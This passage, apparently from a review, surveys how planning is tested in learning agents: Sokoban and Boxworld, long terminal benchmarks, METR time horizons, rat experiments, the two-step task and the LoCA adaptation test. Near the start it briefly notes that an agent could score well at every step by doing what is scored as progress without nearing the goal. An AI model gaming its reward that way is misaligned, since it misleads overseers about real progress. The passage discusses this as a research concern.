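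In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, with over 300 commands in the longest attempts. When they rewarded only complete success, the model never did better than it had before reinforcement learning. When they instead rewarded it for the number of automatic checks its work passed, its success rate on a standard set of terminal tasks rose from 49.4 to 64.0 per cent. This richer signal distinguishes an attempt that passes nine checks out of ten from one that passes none, whereas the first scheme counts both as failures. The change in reward may not explain the whole gain, because one of the team's task collections recorded only pass or fail, so the two schemes may also have been trained on different tasks.

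Yang and colleagues call this a dense process reward, but the model still receives all of it at the end of the attempt. The agent gets more information about how well it did, but not about which commands were responsible. A learned value function has to identify those commands by estimating how well the attempt is going while it is in progress.

Rewards that arrive at each step shorten the credit length. If every useful command earned an immediate reward, the agent could succeed by always taking the action with the highest one, however many commands the task required, because the people who designed the rewards would have already done the planning. Chen and colleagues warn that if training and evaluation signals share the same assumptions about what counts as progress, they can also share the same mistakes. An agent could then score well at every step of a long task by doing what is scored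 as progress, even if it was getting no closer to the goal.

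## Puzzles, games and long computer tasks as tests of planning

A task is a good test of planning if the alternatives to planning fail on it. When every episode has a new layout, an agent can't succeed by memorising a list of moves. When the best choice now depends on choices it has yet to make, it can't judge each choice separately. When it can't undo a mistake, it can't rely on trial and error within an episode.

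An agent can solve a task without planning if the task has only one of these features. For example, it can escape many mazes it has never seen by following one wall, because a wrong turn only delays it. Guez and colleagues therefore tested their networks mainly on tasks with huge numbers of possible layouts, including Sokoban and Boxworld, where a wrong move can make success impossible.

### Sokoban

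In Sokoban, the player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The player can't pull boxes. The level is complete when every box is on a target, and any box may go on any target.

In *boxoban levels*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) published Boxoban, a large collection of levels for training and testing agents. Each level is a ten-by-ten grid, including the outer wall, with four boxes and four targets. In their experiments, the agent earned 10 points for completing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Each episode lasted at most 120 steps.

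The level below is smaller, with two boxes, but it shows how a sensible-looking push can make a level unsolvable. A # is a wall, @ is the player, $ is a box and a dot is a target.

```
#########
#    #  #
# @$ .$.#
#    #  #
#########
```

One target lies in the doorway between the two rooms, directly in line with the player and the first box. Pushing that box to the right is the natural move, but it makes the level unwinnable after a single push. A second push puts the box in the doorway and earns a point, but the other box blocks it from going further. The player can't pull it back, and can't get to its far side because the doorway is the only way through. If the player instead pushes the box up or down after the first push, it gets stuck in a corner.

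To solve the puzzle, the player walks around the first box, goes through the doorway and pushes the second box one square to the right, onto the far target. The player then walks back and pushes the first box into the doorway. This takes 14 moves and earns 11.86 points, ignoring discounting. An agent that blocks the doorway gets its first point on the second step instead of the sixth, but if it then wanders until the episode ends, it finishes with −0.2. An agent that looked two steps ahead and counted only the rewards within those steps would block the doorway.

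A rule against pushing boxes into corners without targets wouldn't prevent the fatal first push, which leaves the box outside a corner. A rule against blocking doorways would prevent it, but the solution ends by blocking the doorway, so that rule needs an exception for when the player has nothing left to do on the other side. An agent that relied on rules of thumb would need many such exceptions.

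The "unfiltered" Boxoban levels come straight from a random generator. There are 900,000 for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and the best DRC network eventually solved 99 per cent of the test levels. To find harder ones, Guez and colleagues used trained networks as filters:

- For the medium set, they trained a small DRC network that kept no memory from one step to the next, until it solved about 95 per cent of unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept those that the network failed to solve in ten attempts. This gave them 450,000 levels for training and 50,000 for validation.
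- For the hard set, they trained a larger DRC network on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85 per cent. They then took the first 3,332 levels from a separate medium set that this network failed to solve in ten attempts.

The network chooses its moves partly at random, so its attempts at a level differ, and a level enters the harder set only if all ten attempts fail. A level that the network solves half the time has about one chance in a thousand of entering the set. Even a level that it solves only one time in ten has just a 35 per cent chance.

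The "hard" levels are therefore hard for one particular network, and some could be easy for a different kind of agent. Some probably need a long chain of dependent pushes, but others may have layouts that were rare in the network's training.

### Boxworld, mazes and Minecraft

In Boxworld, the agent picks up a coloured key, which opens a box of the same colour. That box contains another key, which opens another box, and so on until the agent reaches the goal. Each key works only once. Suppose a red key fits two boxes, one containing a blue key and the other a green one. If only the blue key leads towards the goal, opening the box with the green key uses up the red key and leaves the agent unable to reach the goal.

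In Boxworld, the agent can see from the start which key is in which box, so it can work out the route in advance. In the version that Guez and colleagues used, the correct route had at most four steps and the wrong branches were three boxes long. After 200 million steps of training, DRC solved about 80 per cent of levels, while the best of their ordinary image-processing networks solved about 50 per cent. Several methods eventually came close to 100 per cent. An agent can solve Boxworld by tracing the chain of keys backwards from the goal and ignoring the wrong branches, though most people would call that planning too.

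Planning mistakes are less serious in mazes. Guez and colleagues used a program to generate a new maze for each episode. It scattered 12 to 24 square obstacles over a 32-by-32 grid and placed the agent and the goal at random. Walking into an obstacle ended the episode with a penalty, but the agent lost only 0.01 points for each step of a detour.

| Network | Solved after 1 million steps | Solved after 10 million steps |
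|---|---|---|
| Value iteration network | 80% | 97% |
| DRC | 30% | 99% |
| Plain convolutional network | 3% | 90% |

The value iteration network, whose layers mirror a planning procedure, learned fastest. With more training, though, even a plain network without memory or that structure solved nine in ten mazes. Many of these mazes are probably open enough for an agent to solve by heading towards the goal and stepping around obstacles.

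The Minecraft diamond task is much longer. Minecraft is a video game in which the player gathers materials in a large, randomly generated world and turns them into tools. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and making one involves a chain of prerequisites:

1. Collect wood, and make planks, sticks and a crafting table.
2. Make a wooden pickaxe and use it to mine stone.
3. Make a stone pickaxe and a furnace.
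4. Mine iron ore with the stone pickaxe and smelt it in the furnace.
5. Make an iron pickaxe, then find a diamond and mine it.

DreamerV3, which trains its policy inside a learned model, was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. It received a reward for each of twelve milestones along the way. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings, without practising in the game. It needed more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions to reach a diamond, and succeeded in fewer than 1 per cent of its attempts.

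Despite its length, the diamond task is a weaker test of planning than a hard Sokoban level. The stages come in the same order in every world, so an agent can learn that order once and follow it by habit, even though the terrain changes. Most of the difficulty is in finding the materials and carrying out thousands of small actions without dying.

Changing the goal makes it harder for an agent to rely on a fixed routine. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes an agent that receives its goal as a picture, such as a house with a wooden floor added. The agent learned from internet videos, with later frames serving as the goals for earlier ones, and it can achieve goals it never trained on. It still doesn't need to compare sequences of actions to do this. Pantograph points out that a good value function turns a many-step decision problem into a single-step one,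 because the agent only has to choose the action that makes the goal most likely.

### Language-model agents at the terminal

Developers train today's language-model agents first on text and then partly by reinforcement learning, often on tasks whose results a program can check. Researchers test these agents on long tasks in a computer terminal, such as repairing a broken data-analysis program or reproducing a published experiment.

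Chen and colleagues distinguish three things that "long" can refer to: the number of decisions a task requires, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and the system's ability to keep information between sessions. They also separate the model from its harness, the software that runs its commands, stores its notes and retries after failures. The same model can complete longer tasks in a better harness, so a test score always measures the model and harness together.

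In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 46 long computer tasks in July 2026, with a limit of 90 minutes per task. The models averaged 239 turns per task. A grading program divided each task into subtasks, scored each subtask from 0 to 1 and took a weighted average. A run passed if this average was at least 0.95. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3 per cent of the tasks, and the mean across models was 6.4 per cent.

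Of 782 runs, 50 passed and another 90 came close, scoring between 0.75 and 0.95. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks, but five of its runs scored in that range, one of them 0.94. The low pass rates are partly due to how the tasks were designed. The team repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the tested models, on draft tasks and adjusted the tasks until they were difficult for it but still solvable.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that the team published in October. The team fixed faults in the original tasks and the grading software, added 31 tasks, and doubled the time limit.

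| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 46 | 77 |
| Models | 17 | 15 |
| Time limit | 90 minutes | 3 hours |
| Best pass rate | 28.3% (Grok 4.5) | 48.1% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Mean pass rate | 6.4% | About 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.2% | 41.6% |

A score can change a lot while the model stays the same, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the two tests show. In July it passed 7 of the 46 original tasks, and in October it passed 14 of a group of 47 made up of those tasks and one new one. Extra time is probably not the main reason, because its average score on this group was already 0.53 after one hour and rose only to 0.58 after three. The repairs to the tasks and the harness, or a different setting for how much the model reasons, may have made more difference.

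Most of the new tasks give the agent examples of a hidden program's output and require it to write a program that behaves the same way on new cases. GPT-6 Astra passed 24 of 30 such tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 18. On the other 47 tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 13 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 14, so GPT-6 Astra's overall lead depends on the mix of tasks.

Scores also depend on speed. Across all models, 42 per cent of successes came after the first hour. Hunyuan hy4's successful runs took a median of 58 steps, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 68, but each step took 141 seconds. It ranks fourth with a three-hour limit and would rank ninth with a one-hour limit, even though its ability to plan would be the same.

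### Small errors over many steps

Longer tasks usually differ from shorter ones in other ways, so comparing different benchmarks doesn't show how length itself affects an agent. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) varied length deliberately. They defined a task's length as the number of actions a perfect agent would need to complete it. For example, finding and buying headphones for under $200 on a website has a length of eight, even if a real agent takes more actions. They made tasks longer by inserting steps that no agent could skip, such as permission checks, or by joining several tasks together.

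One study tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both now well behind the best models, on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. As tasks got longer, success rates generally fell slowly at first and then sharply. The sharp drop came early on website tasks and later on operating system and database tasks. The robot tasks became much harder when they were even slightly longer.

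Some drop in success on longer tasks is inevitable for any agent that makes mistakes, because errors accumulate as they do in a world model's chained predictions. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent and cannot be corrected, it will complete a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length with a 50% chance of success |
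|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Each time the error rate falls to a tenth, the agent can handle tasks ten times as long. Recovering from errors has the same effect. If an agent makes an error on one step in a hundred but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, it makes a fatal error on one step in a thousand. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

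A score that falls as tasks get longer doesn't necessarily mean that an agent plans badly. If one agent had an excellent plan but mistyped one command in a hundred, and another typed perfectly but chose a bad next step just as often, their scores would fall at the same rate.

Wang and colleagues mostly found that success declined gently and then collapsed as tasks got longer. A constant error rate per step doesn't explain this pattern, because it would make success fall fastest at the start. Either the agents made more errors per step on longer tasks, or the later extensions added more steps than the earlier ones.

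Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the failed attempts into seven categories. Misreading the environment, misunderstanding the instructions, planning errors, and building on an earlier mistake together accounted for 72.5 per cent of failures. The other three categories were false assumptions, loss of information that no longer fitted in the model's memory, and "catastrophic forgetting", in which the agent ignores an instruction that is still in its memory. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer.

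In a check of 40 attempts, the language model's labels agreed with a human expert's at 0.84, compared with 0.61 between two human experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The human experts thus often disagreed about why an attempt failed, which is understandable because one attempt can belong to several categories.

The "planning error" label also covers mistakes that may not involve planning, because it describes which steps an agent chose and not how it chose them. In one example, an agent looking for the most popular answer on a website never sorted the answers by votes, and then cited one with few votes. The agent may have planned badly, or it may have picked an answer it had just seen without planning at all.

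### Measuring tasks in human time

The best-known measure of how well language models handle long tasks is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in 2025. It uses the time that a task takes skilled people, instead of the number of steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

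chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for the task and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, and this value of h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. With b = 1, a model with a time horizon of four hours would succeed at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. A programmer may write and test a piece of code in many small stages, while a model often writes it all at once. A task that takes a person ten hours may therefore require far fewer decisions from a model than from the person.

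According to METR (2026), the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months, which would multiply the time horizon by ten in a year. METR's previous tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so it needed harder ones. On these new tasks, which have checkable answers, public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours.

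The growth rate is more certain than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of ten hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

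Each doubling in task length also may not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

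METR's results also show that agents' failures are far from independent. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random slips, it would have succeeded about half the time on each task near its time horizon. Most of its failures came from something specific to the task, such as a skill it lacked or a poor approach it chose each time.

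A long time horizon doesn't show that a model makes long plans. METR excludes tasks that people could split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. If an agent remembers its earlier attempts and the error messages show where to look next, it can do this well by fixing one fault at a time, and may never need to predict more than the effect of its next repair.

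## Tests that change the rewards or the routes after training

Psychologists have long distinguished planning from habit in rats by changing one fact about a maze task the animal has already learned. They let the rat discover the change without letting it practise the whole route again, then watch its next attempt.

The earlier example of the two corridors is a test of this kind. When the reward on the left fell, the agent with the notebook changed its route at once, while the Q-learning agent had to repeat the old route before its stored values reflected the change.

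### Three experiments with rats

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats in a maze once a day. Some rats found food at the end every time and made fewer wrong turns as the days passed. Others found nothing for ten days and improved much less. On the eleventh day these rats found food too, and on the twelfth they made about as few errors as the rats that had found it every day. They had apparently learned the layout without any reward, which psychologists call latent learning. A basic Q-learning agent whose values start at zero couldn't do this, because it learns nothing until it finds a reward and then passes value back only one step per run through the maze.

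Tolman and Honzik also tested detours. Their second maze had a short, a medium and a long route to the food, and the short and medium routes shared their final stretch. When a barrier blocked the short route near its beginning, rats went back and took the medium one. When the barrier was in the shared stretch, most went back and took the long route. A rat that just switched to its second-favourite route would have tried the medium one first.

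The third kind of test, outcome devaluation, changes how much the animal wants the reward. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food while giving them another kind for free. Away from the lever, they then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two foods. When they returned the lever, rats that had come to dislike the lever's food pressed it less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. The lever delivered no food during this test, because tasting the disliked food after pressing could have taught the rats to stop.

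Rats sometimes fail these tests. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) explain in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that after long training under suitable conditions, animals keep working for a food they no longer want. Many researchers interpret this as a shift from model-based to model-free control.

Artificial agents can take similar tests. *Phasor Agents* (2026) describes a grid world that agents first explore without reward. As soon as a goal appeared, Dyna-Q, which records its steps, reached it in 65.8 per cent of attempts, before it could learn the way from any rewarded attempt. In the mazes of *Latent learning* (2025), agents train to reach 15 objects and then have to find 5 others that they have only passed on the way. *Latent learning* argues that remembering specific episodes helps agents reuse such experience.

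*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that language models also perform better after exploring without reward. Improvement alone is weaker evidence that a model has learned a map than success at the first attempt, because the model may have learned only how to use the available commands.

### The two-step task

Devaluation yields little data, because an experimenter can put an animal off a food only once. The two-step task avoids this by changing the values of the options a little on every trial. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had 17 people play it for 201 trials each.

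On each trial, the player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to screen a 70 per cent of the time and to screen b the other 30 per cent. Choosing B reverses these percentages. On either screen, the player chooses between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out. These chances drift between 25 and 75 per cent, so the player has to keep learning.

Trials with a rare transition are the most informative. Suppose the player chooses A, lands on b and wins. To keep the arithmetic short, assume each screen has only one symbol, every value starts at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5.

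A model-free learner raises the value of the choice that came before the reward. The value of A rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, the value of B stays at 0.5, and the learner repeats A.

A model-based learner credits the screen where it won. The value of b rises to 0.75, and a stays at 0.5. It then works out what each choice is worth:

- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

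It switches to B, because B is the better way to get back to b. The same calculation gives the other three cases.

| What happened after choosing A | Model-free values of A and B | Model-based values of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.75, 0.5: repeat | 0.675, 0.575: repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.25, 0.5: switch | 0.325, 0.425: switch |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.75, 0.5: repeat | 0.575, 0.675: switch |
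| Rare transition, no reward | 0.25, 0.5: switch | 0.425, 0.325: repeat |

Participants showed both patterns. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice overall, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. When Daw and colleagues fitted a combination of both strategies to each person's choices, the median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based.

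### A network with the model-based pattern

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) and *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind tested a recurrent network on a simplified version of the task. They trained it over many episodes with a model-free method, giving it the current observation and its previous action and reward as inputs. They then fixed its weights, so any further learning had to happen in its activations.

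The network showed the model-based pattern, tending to switch its first choice after a rare transition led to a reward. It was trained by reinforcing successful actions, but the way it learned within an episode looked model-based. Wang and colleagues proposed that the brain may work similarly, with slow learning from rewards shaping a faster learning process in the prefrontal cortex.

Networks can also reproduce something like the difference between habits and goal-directed choices. In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) built an agent from two recurrent networks, a constrained one that learns simple default behaviour and an unconstrained one that can override it. The agent learned to go to whichever of two goals a cue indicated, although one goal came up more often in training. When the researchers removed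 the unconstrained network, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the more common goal. The complete agent followed the cue, but it had practised reaching both goals, so it didn't need to plan.

### Habits that look like plans

A player can produce the model-based pattern in the two-step task without ever predicting where A or B leads. It only has to follow four rules:

- After a reward on screen a, choose A.
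- After a reward on screen b, choose B.
- After no reward on screen a, choose B.
- After no reward on screen b, choose A.

These rules give the same choice as the model-based learner in every row of the table. They work because a reward on b is evidence that b is currently the better screen, and B usually leads there. An agent can learn them by model-free trial and error if it treats the last trial's result as part of its current state. Akam and colleagues call this strategy "reward-as-cue".

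Reward-as-cue has been simulated on a version of the task with 80/20 transitions and one symbol per screen. One screen paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the two swapped every 50 trials. Reward-as-cue earned more than the ordinary model-free learners, so an agent that trains for long enough may adopt it. It can be distinguished from a model-based learner because its choices depend only on the last trial, while a model-based learner's choices reflect many earlier ones.

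A second strategy removes even that difference. The agent uses all its recent results to keep a running estimate of which screen is better, and has a fixed response to each possibility. In the simulations, this "latent-state" agent earned about as much as the model-based one, and the usual analyses of their choices gave very similar results for both. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting competing models to the data, and the differences were small even with sessions of 10,000 trials.

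They doubt that this explains the results in people, who usually play about 200 trials and know from the instructions how the task works. It is more likely to explain the results of a recurrent network, which trains for far longer and can easily store an estimate of the better screen in its activations. The model-based pattern shows that such a network has learned something about the structure of its task, but its choices alone do not show that it predicts which screen each action leads to.

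The 80/20 version also has a statistical flaw, because even a model-free learner, whose updates ignore transitions, shows part of the model-based pattern. When the learner strongly prefers one option, that option is usually the correct one, and correct choices produce more rewarded common transitions and more unrewarded rare ones. The learner then repeats its choice because it already preferred it. Akam and colleagues found that the false signal disappeared when their analysis accounted for whether each choice had been correct. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) also showed that small design changes can make purely model-free agents look model-based.

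Akam and colleagues suggest three remedies for the deeper problem. Experimenters can limit training, which leaves less time to learn such shortcuts, or measure neural activity as well as behaviour. They can also change the transitions from time to time, so that A leads mostly to b. The rule "after a reward on b, choose B" then stops working, while a planner that keeps its model up to date can adjust easily. This third remedy seems the most useful for an artificial agent, though a network with enough training could still learn a fixed response to every combination of good screen and current transitions.

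Conversely, a planner can look model-free if it chooses whole sequences of actions, such as "A, then the left symbol", and carries them out whatever happens in between. After a win it repeats the sequence, even if a rare transition led to the win. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, redesigned the task so that repeating a sequence would no longer look like model-free learning. They found that people both choose sequences by planning and learn the values of single actions without a model.

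### Planning that earns nothing

An agent that learns from rewards has little reason to learn to plan unless planning pays. In the original two-step task it doesn't. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the model-based agent won on 55.7 per cent of trials and the model-free agent on 55.8 per cent, while random choices won on 50 per cent. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, got the same result over a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness, and traced it to five features of the task:

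- The payout chances are too similar. With a range of 25 to 75 per cent, two options differ by only about 17 percentage points on average.
- The chances drift slowly, so a model-free learner can keep up.
- Because of the rare transitions, a planner often fails to reach the screen it wanted.
- The second choice makes the first one less important, since either screen is likely to have one fairly good option.
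- A single win or loss reveals little about an option's true chance of paying out.

People relied on planning more when Kool and colleagues designed a version of the two-step task in which, unlike in the original, planning earned more reward. People may hardly plan at all in the original. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that either patients with brain damage or healthy people planned on the two-step task. But in a board game where players try to get four pieces in a row, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex played worse than the other participants and looked fewer moves ahead. A weak model-based pattern in the two-step task is therefore poor evidence that a person or an agent can't plan.

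### The successor representation

Between a Q table and a full model is a third kind of knowledge, which adapts to some changes and not others. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, records how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future. Later visits count for less, just as later rewards do. If rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches, the value of an action is

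Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′)

where M(s, a, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s′) is the reward for arriving there.

In the two corridors, with γ = 0.9, the agent's table for the start looks like this:

| Choice at the start | L1 | L2 | Left exit | R1 | Right exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

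The left exit has a reward of 10 and the right exit a reward of 8, so turning left is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and turning right is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. When the reward on the left falls to 1, the agent only has to change R for the left exit. It then calculates, without simulating either walk, that turning left is worth 0.81, so it turns right on its next attempt, as the agent with the notebook did.

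Now suppose that the rewards stay at 10 and 8, but L2 leads to the right exit and R1 to the left one. Each agent visits L2 and R1 once and discovers this. The agent with the notebook recalculates, gets 0.81 × 8 = 6.48 for left and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for right, and turns right. The successor agent has corrected its entries for L2 and R1, but its two rows for the start won't change until it walks the corridors again. They still give 8.1 for left and 7.2 for right, so it turns left.

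This agent can fail even when only the reward changes, because its expected visits depend on its policy. In a larger maze, an agent that always heads north may expect almost no visits to the southern rooms. If a large reward appears there, the agent multiplies it by an expected number of visits close to zero and does not go south.

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested how well people adjust to changes in rewards and routes. Participants first learned two chains of states, one of which ended in a larger reward. They then practised only the later part of each chain, where either the final rewards or the connections between states had been swapped. Finally, they judged which starting state was better. A model-free learner would fail to adjust to either change, while a full planner would adjust to both. Participants adjusted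 to both, but more successfully when the rewards had changed. The researchers concluded that people probably combine a successor representation with some model-based calculation.

An agent that passes a devaluation test might have a successor representation but no procedure for comparing possible futures step by step. Changing a route is a stricter test than changing a reward.

### The LoCA test

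The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, which van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues introduced in *The LoCA Regret* (2020), applies the logic of the rat experiments to artificial agents. The agent's world has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Close to T1 is a one-way passage, and an agent that has gone through it can't come back. The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains in the whole world. T1 is worth 4 points and T2 is worth 2, so it learns to head for T1 from most places.
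2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent starts every episode beyond the one-way passage, so it can discover the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the world.
3. The agent trains in the whole world again, with the new rewards. The researchers test it at the start of this phase and at regular intervals, from places roughly midway between T1 and T2, and count how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

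An ideal model-based agent goes to T2 from the first test of phase 3. The LoCA regret measures how much extra training other agents need. An agent that failed every test for 1,000 training steps and then passed every one would have a regret of 1,000.

On a small grid, Q-learning had a regret of 39,520. A model-based agent that fully recalculated its values after each step had a regret of zero, even when it learned its model ten times more slowly. The measure therefore doesn't penalise slow learning in the first phase, which can have many causes besides a lack of planning.

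Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, which searches with a learned model, on a version of MountainCar with a second end point at the bottom of the hill. They compared it with Sarsa(λ), a model-free method that passes credit back over several steps at once. MuZero's regret ranged from 2,240 to 6,120 depending on its settings, which was always lower than Sarsa(λ)'s 7,300 but never close to zero. Doubling the number of simulations in its search made little difference. This is a weak result on a simple task for a method that had set records on Atari games.

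A possible explanation comes from other experiments on the grid, in which the team compared models that predicted where the agent would be after one, two or five steps.

| Steps predicted at once | Regret without the first two phases | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| 5 | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Longer predictions helped an agent that was learning the task from scratch but made it much worse at adapting. The agent's position in five steps depends on the next action and the four after it, so the model learns to predict what happens under the agent's old policy. In phase 3, it predicts that a move towards T2 will soon be followed by a turn back to T1. A successor representation has the same weakness. MuZero's value estimates also depend on its past policy, though van Seijen and colleagues did not show that this caused its regret.

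### Planners with the wrong model

The size of the LoCA regret is hard to interpret, because even a model-free agent will eventually adapt once it can train throughout the world again. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues therefore replaced it with a yes-or-no result in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). During phase 2, they test the agent from starting points throughout the world while it still trains only near T1. An agent counts as adaptive if it gets close to the best possible return in both phase 1 and phase 2. If it never masters phase 1, the test is inconclusive.

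Three simple model-based agents performed about equally well in phase 1, but small differences in design determined which of them adapted. The first adapted because it used its one-step model to update the values of randomly chosen states. The second used the same model but updated only the state it was in, so in phase 2 the values outside the area around T1 never changed. The third used a two-step model based on its old policy. The second and third agents failed to adapt and did worse than Sarsa(λ), which kept walking to T1 for its single point while they mostly wandered back and forth.

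Wan and colleagues also tested DreamerV2, which trains its policy on experience simulated by its learned model, and PlaNet, a related agent that searches for a good sequence of actions each time it acts. The agents had to move a jointed arm to one of two targets, with only images as input. Both did well in phase 1 and failed in phase 2.

The cause was the stored experience on which both agents train their models. When it still contained data from phase 1, the model mixed old and new rewards and overestimated the reward for T1. When the researchers cleared it at the start of phase 2 and refilled it with new experience, the model learned the correct reward for T1 but lost what it had learned about the rest of the environment. Neural networks often lose old knowledge when they train only on new data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A Dyna agent with a simpler, linear model passed a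 LoCA version of MountainCar, but one with neural networks did not.

A failed LoCA test doesn't show that an agent lacks a planning procedure. PlaNet plans every time it acts, and it failed because its model was wrong. Passing doesn't prove decision-time planning either, because an agent may train for a long time in phase 2 and can use its model to revise its whole policy before the next test. DreamerV2 acts without searching, so it could pass only through this kind of background planning. The test measures whether new information affects the agent's decisions in places it has not revisited, which requires an accurate model and some effective use of it.

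### Repairing the memory

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, changed only how the memory discards old data. An ordinary memory deletes its oldest entry when it is full. Theirs deletes the oldest entry from the same neighbourhood as the new one, once that neighbourhood has enough entries, so new experience near T1 replaces only old experience near T1. To identify neighbours, a network learns in advance how close states are, measured by the actions needed to get from one to another.

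With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna-Q all passed. DreamerV2's predicted reward at T1 fell from about 2.5 with a large ordinary memory to about 1, the correct value, with the new memory. In MountainCar, the new memory held about 30,000 steps, while the best ordinary one held 4.5 million and still failed. The planning procedures had not changed, so these results strongly support the view that the models caused the earlier failures.

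In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) divided the model instead. Their agent sorts states into groups with similar rewards and gives each group its own memory and reward predictor. When it receives a reward that doesn't fit, it clears the old data for that group and retrains only its predictor. Versions of Dyna-Q, PlaNet and Dreamer with this design adapted much faster than those with local forgetting. They also passed two harder versions of the test, one with noisy rewards and one where the area around T1 also became slippery.

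Both repairs are fairly well suited to the test. In every run, the agents of Alver and colleagues divided the world into T1, T2 and everywhere else, which matches how LoCA is built. A world with many different rewards might be harder to divide this way. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that their arm needs only about 25 actions to reach a target, and that more distant goals would require better planning as well as a better model. Neither team blocked a route in the part of the world that the agent could no longer visit, so passing the test is little evidence of how these agents would handle a detour.

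### Newer agents in changed worlds

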